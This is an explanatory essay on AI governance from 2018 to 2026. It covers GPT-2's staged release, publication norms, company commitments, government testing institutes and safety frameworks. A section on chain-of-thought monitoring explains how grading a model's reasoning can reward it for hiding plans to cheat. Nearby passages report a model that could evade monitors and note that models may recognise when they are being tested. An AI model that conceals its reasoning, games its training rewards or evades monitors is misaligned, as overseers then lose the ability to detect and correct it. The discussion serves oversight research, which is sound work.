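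### Google's employees and Project Maven

Google's employees got a clearer result in 2018 by threatening to withhold their work. Google had a contract with the American defence department for Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen resigned.

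On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Gizmodo reported that she called the backlash terrible for the company. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would continue other work with the military.

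The protest probably succeeded because Google needed its AI engineers, who could easily find jobs elsewhere, more than it needed this contract. Leaked emails published by The Intercept showed that managers hoped the work would grow, but it was still small compared with Google's advertising business. The employees changed Google's policy, but the defence department continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

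Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. It did not need anyone else's consent to do so. In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that companies and governments in democracies should work together on AI that supports national security. Google kept a general commitment to international law and human rights.

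## Research norms on publication, ethics review and training methods, 2019 to 2026

The principles of the 2010s did little to help researchers decide whether to publish a particular result. Most AI researchers shared their papers, code and trained models freely so that others could check the work and build on it. OpenAI broke with this custom in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version.

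### GPT-2 in four stages

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word by training on the text of 8 million web pages, and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abuse. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but not the training code or dataset. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped to limit how many did so while the field discussed what to do. It said it was not sure the decision was right.

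In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. Before each step it considered how easily people could get coherent text from the next version, whether anyone seemed to be misusing the current one, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It also estimated how soon someone else would publish a similar model.

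| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help researchers detect machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the experience so far, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models privately |
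| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

Four research institutions studied the unreleased versions of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train the model further to produce propaganda. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next largest 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI released the full model partly because the final increase was small. That reasoning is sound for a single step, but a developer who compares each version only with the previous one could release a dangerous model after a series of small increases.

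The detection program identified about 95 per cent of the full model's text, and OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9 per cent or more. If machines wrote 10,000 of a million posts, a program that classified 95 per cent of both human and machine text correctly would catch 9,500 of the machine posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people. At 99.9 per cent, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

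By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged it could not know about every threat. The lack of evidence does not show whether the caution was necessary. Misuse may have been rare because the model was not very useful to spammers, or because few people could yet obtain a model of that size.

### The people who reproduced it

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Several groups followed OpenAI's example of withholding models. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release the large version. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first held back the largest versions of its own model, Grover.

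Connor Leahy, then a student in Germany, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and planned to release it, but decided not to. OpenAI helped him test the copy, which was much weaker than the original. In *Addendum* he explained that someone could still use it as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing it would undermine his argument for restraint.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a full-size copy of GPT-2 in August 2019. *OpenGPT-2* estimated that training the model from scratch would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google had provided. The students had not worked on language models before and adapted code that the Grover team had published. They wanted to show that many others could do the same, which would mean that withholding the model protected nobody.

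OpenAI's nine-month plan therefore kept a full-size model from the public for about six months. Staged release can fail sooner if someone leaks the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first let people use it online. Computing also becomes cheaper, and by 2024 a programmer could reproduce the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

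### For and against publication

The case for withholding results depends on whether attackers or defenders can make better use of them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it. Defenders benefit if a good remedy exists and they can spread it easily.

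Software flaws usually meet both conditions for defenders. A researcher warns the manufacturer, which can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe thought openness probably brought weaker security benefits in AI than in software. They did not count its other benefits, such as faster scientific progress, so their argument alone does not show that AI researchers should publish less.

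Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued for openness in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He accepted restrictions on technologies that cause physical destruction, such as nuclear weapons, but thought technologies that deceive people lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Stalin's censors could fool people by erasing his enemies from photographs when few knew that photographs could be faked, but nearly everyone now knows about Photoshop. Zhang also valued open models because researchers can check and extend them. He would accept a short delay if OpenAI named a release date.

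Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described a largely negative reaction from language researchers, some of whom suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text written by similar models.

Zhang's comparison with Photoshop only partly works. A reader who knows that fake articles exist still has to work out which ones are fake, and may start to doubt genuine ones. OpenAI had also warned the public about GPT-2 without releasing it, so people could learn about the risk without access to the weights. The point about detection is stronger, because outside researchers needed examples of the model's writing. OpenAI met some of that need in May by publishing samples.

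### Why one publisher is enough

A norm against publishing can fail even if everyone involved wants the best for the public. As Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, if several people can each release something, the most optimistic of them effectively decides, and that person is likely to have overestimated its value.

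For example, publishing a certain result would have a value of −1 on some scale, so it would do more harm than good. Each researcher's estimate of that value contains an independent random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher publishes if the estimate comes out above 0, which takes an error greater than 1. The chance of this, *p*, is about 16 per cent. With *N* researchers, the chance that at least one publishes is

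1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

This comes to 50 per cent with four researchers, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person allow for this by requiring a more favourable estimate before acting. If the true values of results vary around 0 with the same spread as the errors in estimating them, four researchers should each publish only when their estimate exceeds 1. The chance that somebody publishes the harmful result then falls to 9 per cent, while a result with a value of +1 would still be published 94 per cent of the time.

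The remedy works only if all four apply it. Joliot's group defeated Szilard's plan in 1939 by declining to take part. The Brown students likewise defeated OpenAI's plan, sincerely believing that release would help. Discussion can also reduce the problem, because people who share their reasons may correct one another's errors. Leahy held back after OpenAI talked to him. The Brown students say they tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and got no answer. OpenAI found it hard to know whom to contact at other organizations about unreleased work.

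Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise each researcher can use the others as an excuse and everyone publishes.

### Ethics statements and ethics review

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad effects on society. It did not ask authors to withhold anything. The statement did not count towards the page limit. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that guidance was thin. Authors could state that they foresaw no effects if their work was theoretical, and a poor statement alone was not grounds for rejection.

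*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected the statements from all the papers at the 2020 conference. Authors tended to write more about benefits than harms, and many discussed familiar subjects such as privacy and fairness. A separate survey of 50 researchers found "nonchalance" towards the requirement, and some called it a burden, although most spent less than two hours on their statements. The survey was small, and 2020 was the first year of the requirement, so these findings do not show what authors might have written with practice and better instructions.

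Authors had a reason to be positive, since they wanted their work accepted. Research funders create a similar incentive. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders usually ask applicants how their work will benefit society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, on which authors reported whether they had discussed possible negative effects and answered questions about matters such as reproducibility and the treatment of human participants. The checklist gave authors the guidance they had lacked, and those with little to say no longer had to fill a section. It also made ethics part of the same routine as the technical checks, though authors can tick a box with even less thought than they gave the statement.

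Stanford University had more leverage over its researchers. *ESR* (2021) describes the Ethics and Society Review that it set up in 2020 for applicants to one of its main AI grant programmes. Universities already had boards to protect people who take part in experiments, but those boards do not usually consider harm to society. Stanford's applicants discussed such harm with a panel and worked out how to reduce it. They could not receive the money until they had completed the review.

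In surveys and interviews, 58 per cent of the researchers who had gone through the process felt that it had influenced the design of their project. All of them were willing to submit future projects. These are the researchers' own impressions, reported by the people who ran the review, and they do not show whether the changes prevented any harm. Still, the panel could influence a project before it began, whereas NeurIPS authors wrote their statements after doing the research.

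Like NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, the grant condition did not apply to privately funded research. Some companies have set up internal review bodies instead. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) mentions one set up at Microsoft Research in 2013 and another at Google DeepMind in 2019.

### Secrecy for commercial reasons

Leading AI companies became more secretive after 2022, though seldom in the way OpenAI had tried with GPT-2. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, training data or training method. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position.

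Withholding a result for profit can look the same from outside as withholding it for safety. With GPT-2, OpenAI explained what harms it feared, gave outside researchers access to the larger versions, said what might change its plans, and then released the model. A company that mainly wants to protect its revenue has no reason to do any of this, and may especially want to hide the details an independent assessor would need. Selling access to a model while keeping the weights private serves both profit and safety, because the company can charge customers and cut off those who misuse it.

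*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board, rather than the developer, decide who could examine a model early in a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering report, and companies would find it harder to present commercial secrecy as caution.

Companies can also have commercial reasons to release models openly. In October 2022 Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board to say he wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He argued that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money (quoted in Willison, 2026). The email became public in a 2026 lawsuit.

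Other developers kept publishing weights, including Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released a strong model, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, as quoted by uzyn in *OpenAI on Open AI Strategy*. He added that not all his colleagues agreed. OpenAI released two open-weight language models that August, its first since GPT-2. Companies now decide on releases mainly through their own safety frameworks, and they have no shared norm for when to withhold a model.

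### Training that could hide a model's reasoning

A newer norm concerns how companies train models. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other AI systems to read this text for signs that a model intends to cheat or break its instructions. The method helps only while the written reasoning is a fairly good guide to what the model does.

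The norm is to avoid rewarding or punishing a model's written reasoning during training, because doing so can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. Developers train a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an honest attempt earns 6 points and cheating earns 10, and the developer deducts 5 points whenever the written reasoning reveals cheating. Open cheating now earns 5 points, less than honesty, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 10, so the training favours concealment. If scores do not depend on the reasoning, the model gains nothing by hiding a plan to cheat, and the developer can find the plan and correct the task.

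Developers could also lose readable reasoning through changes in a model's design, since a model can do some of its reasoning in internal numbers that it never turns into words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) names this risk along with changes to training rewards. It also cites evidence that models have to write out their reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks, which gives a monitor something to read. If a design let a model do more work internally, tasks would presumably have to be harder before the model needed to write out its reasoning.

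In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They recommended that developers measure how monitorable this reasoning is and consider the results when training and releasing models. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute. Agreement among competitors was unusually broad, but the researchers could not commit their employers to the recommendations.

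OpenAI has gone furthest in public towards adopting the norm as company policy. Even so, it disclosed that it had accidentally shown automated graders the written reasoning of some recent models during training, and that the resulting scores had influenced those models. It concluded that this had not noticeably damaged its ability to monitor them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. Redwood is an independent safety research organization, so its agreement makes OpenAI's conclusion more credible. But outsiders learned of the mistake only because OpenAI disclosed it, and a reviewer of a company's published analysis has to rely largely on what the company chose to include.

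In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the 2025 paper.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Its tests also suggested that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI said that preserving its ability to monitor reasoning remained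 a core research goal, and it released Astra with additional monitoring.

Better behaviour in tests is reassuring, but it cannot fully replace readable reasoning. Evaluators read a model's reasoning to find out whether it behaved well for the right reasons or merely recognised a test. As the reasoning becomes less informative, they have less evidence that the other results can be trusted.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers reports that Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same parts of the model several times before it produces the next piece of text. Several safety experts feared that competitors would copy the design and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

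Because the design is reportedly more efficient, a developer that avoids it may have higher costs than its rivals. As in the two-developer problem, each developer is tempted to drop a precaution, in this case readable reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

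Such a standard would need a way to measure compliance. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes using an AI system to score whether a reader can follow the written reasoning and whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. A minimum score would let companies change their designs as long as the reasoning remained usable. But the scores would not prove that a model reveals its intentions when it has a reason to hide them, so assessors would need adversarial tests too. They would also need access to the original reasoning, which OpenAI has hidden from users since 2024, partly for competitive reasons.

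## Companies' promises to governments and whether they kept them, 2023 to 2026

Outside assessors can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. In 2023 and 2024, governments asked the leading companies to promise more outside testing, tighter security and public reports on new models. Most of the companies agreed, though nobody set a penalty for breaking a promise.

### Washington, Bletchley, Seoul and Beijing

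In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them. Before major releases, the companies would have their own staff and outside experts try to make a model misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. The testers would look for help with weapons or hacking, and for any ability of the model to copy itself. The companies also promised to

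- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated images and audio
- publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do
- study the risks AI poses to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments were to last until regulations covering much the same ground came into force. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, so they didn't cover products already on sale or new models slightly weaker than a rival's best. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple signed in July 2024.

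The UK government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the ten countries, the European Union and the companies at a session on testing. China attended the summit but is not listed. In a press release, the UK government announced an agreement that governments had a role in ensuring that outsiders tested frontier models, so that companies would no longer be the only judges of their own safety. The agreement fell well short of a promise by each company to hand over each model by a certain date.

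At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were easier to check than earlier promises. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, explaining which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each also promised to state what level of risk it considered intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below that level. The signatories included xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more companies joined later.

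In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association with close ties to the Chinese government. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models could do. Many of these promises resembled the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese companies did not promise to name a level of risk at which they would stop.

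### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. It divided the eight commitments into 30 smaller promises, each taken from the original wording. A company received 1 point for a promise if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept it, and 0 if not. News reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count.

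Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. All four then settled the rest together. They blamed many of the disagreements on vague wording, such as a promise to work on "advancing privacy".

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied more between promises than between companies.

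| Promise | Result | How companies earned or lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-generated images and audio | 92% on average | Companies with no such models got the points automatically; the eight that had them averaged 84% |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 companies | Membership of an American government consortium was enough |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average | Eight companies scored 0 |
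| Protect model weights | 17% on average | Eleven companies scored 0, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect insider threats |
| Share information with government | 2 of 16 companies | OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the American testing institute |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 companies | No company published enough evidence |

In one place, Wang and colleagues also give 22.9 per cent for the protection of model weights, but their scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.

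A company could score 0 on a commitment and still have kept it, because only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done. A company might guard its weights closely but not say how, since the details could help a thief. It may also be unable to disclose information it has shared with a government in confidence. For security promises, the study is therefore a better measure of what companies disclosed than of what they did. Companies have less of an excuse for publishing no report on a significant new model, because they had promised to publish one.

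A score of 1 rests on the company's own account, so it doesn't prove good conduct. Wang and colleagues thought encryption on Meta's platforms made child abuse harder to detect, but they still gave the company the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations. The scores also don't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers.

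Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want companies to report on their progress, perhaps after six months. Some promises were a poor fit for some signatories, such as a promise to protect model weights from a firm that mostly uses other companies' models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month they promised the White House they would establish or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on topics such as how to write a safety framework, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about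 weaknesses in their models, threats to them and worrying new capabilities.

Forum members averaged 74 per cent in the study, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Membership may have helped, since the forum wrote some of its guidance partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. But one of the 30 points went largely to companies that shared information on risks through the forum, and this accounts for up to 3 percentage points of the gap. The members were also among the largest AI developers and had all signed in the first round, so they might have scored well without the forum.

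Inflection, the seventh company in that first round, did not belong to the forum and scored only 37 per cent. Its score is weak evidence about the effect of membership, because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024.

The forum gives rivals somewhere to discuss safety problems that they might otherwise hide from one another. Unlike the nuclear industry's institute, it does not inspect its members, and it cannot fine them or stop a release. It also depends on the companies it would have to judge. If journalists or customers noticed that a member had ignored its promises to a government, they, rather than the forum, would have to hold it to account.

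### The Seoul deadline and late safety reports

Companies that missed the Seoul deadline broke a promise, because they had committed to publishing their safety policies by then. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted published policies from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by that point. The 12 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the eight without one. xAI had produced only a draft in time for the summit. It promised to revise the draft within three months but did not publish a finished version until August.

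More than half of the signatories published something, and several, including Meta and Amazon, did so in the last days before the summit. The deadline probably made them act sooner. Those that published nothing suffered no penalty.

Three disputes in 2025 concerned reports on individual models:

- Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, calling it experimental, and published its first safety report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.
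- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, and said it did not need one because the model was not at the frontier.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report about six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had by then criticised the omission in public.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence under the White House text, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. Google's is weaker, because the public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran the same risks whatever Google called the release. But under the Seoul text, companies were expected to be open about how they carried out their commitments, with no set date for each model's report, and they could withhold sensitive commercial information. The MPs could fairly say that Google had ignored the purpose of the promise, but it was harder to show that it had breached the wording. The xAI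 case also shows that rivals will sometimes criticise each other in public, which the forum does not do.

### Testing by government institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute was formally established in February 2024 and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts British government support for its institute at £360 million and the American institute's 2026 funding at about $10 million. The two figures may cover different periods, but the British institute is clearly larger.

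Neither the British nor the American AI safety institute began with a legal power to demand access to a model. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute any access before a release. Anthropic then let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to models before and after release. These agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

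In return, the companies got help securing their models. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic worked with both institutes in 2025 to test and strengthen their models' safeguards. By OpenAI's account, American testers found a way for an attacker to take control of a user's session with ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks online, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. Testers who know about weapons or hacking can find faults that a company's staff would miss, and a government's involvement may reassure customers.

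The institutes had to be discreet to keep this access. In January 2026 a member of the British parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given Britain's institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say which models the institute had received, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also meant the public could not tell which companies were cooperating, so a company that held back a model risked little embarrassment.

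Even a thorough test can miss a danger if the model recognises that it is being tested. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

### When access stopped

In spring 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and The Star reported that security experts cited them widely.

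On 12 June the American commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it could not easily comply otherwise, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The government later relaxed the restrictions. Delegates from several countries' safety institutes met in Seoul and asked the United States to give them information earlier if it took such steps again, Yoo (2026) reported in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

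Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the British institute access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, after the institute had tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that similar American organizations did get access. Anthropic did not publicly explain why.

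Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their next models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". The British institute could have tested the models after the Americans, but a company that releases a model soon after the American review leaves no time for a second one.

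On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Neither the president's spokespeople nor the two companies immediately commented, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He warned that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

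His caution seems justified. The reversal removed an obstacle for companies that wanted to cooperate, but did not oblige them to. It is also unclear whether the administration was behind Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 or Anthropic made it alone. The reversal should prevent a repeat if the administration was responsible, but Anthropic could do the same again if the decision was its own. British access depends on the consent of both the companies and the American government, but in 2023 the British government negotiated mainly with the companies.

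Britain could make testing compulsory. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By August 2026 the government was reconsidering, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A British law could stop a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but it could not make the American government let the company hand the model over for testing, so British customers might get new models later.

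### The EU's code of practice

The European Union, by contrast, attached a voluntary code to a law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document those models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act sets out these duties in broad terms. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, which explains how a company can meet them.

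The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most powerful models. It calls for them to write a safety framework and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time they release the model.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the largest Chinese developers did not sign. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act.

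A company that signs the EU's code of practice can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission then focuses on whether the company follows the code. A company that refuses has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them, and can expect more requests for information. The AI Office also told signatories that it would treat them as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every measure in the first year. This was a modest reward, but it seems to have been enough to persuade most of the large American developers to sign.

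| | White House and Seoul commitments | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must show compliance | Nobody, apart from promises to publish | Every developer the act covers, through the code or another method |
| Who receives the evidence | The public, if the company publishes it | The AI Office, with less for the public |
| If a company does not sign | It has made no promise | The act still applies |
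| If a company breaks its promise | Its reputation may suffer | The Commission can investigate, and fine it for breaching the act |

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, which the British institute cannot do. But the act does not require companies to submit new models for government testing before release. In September 2026 Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the older Mythos 5 rather than the new version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

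## Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, 2023 to 2026

Several developers had been writing their own safety frameworks since 2023, before the EU's code called for them in 2025. The main component of a framework is the capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. The company usually chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

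### From a danger to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can identify a plausible way for AI to cause harm on that scale and can measure the capability involved. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualified in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

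Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, because an employee or the model itself could do damage before release.

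OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score would be a warning sign. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. Outside experts may then run slower, more thorough tests. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, considers all the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It also reviews the safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

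### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

After early tests in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had reached this level. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and started monitoring Astra for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent.

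OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it wrote a file that could take over a computer when a well-defended browser opened it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

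On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. The Critical threshold refers to many systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore probably relied on judgement as well as test scores, and it chose the more cautious classification.

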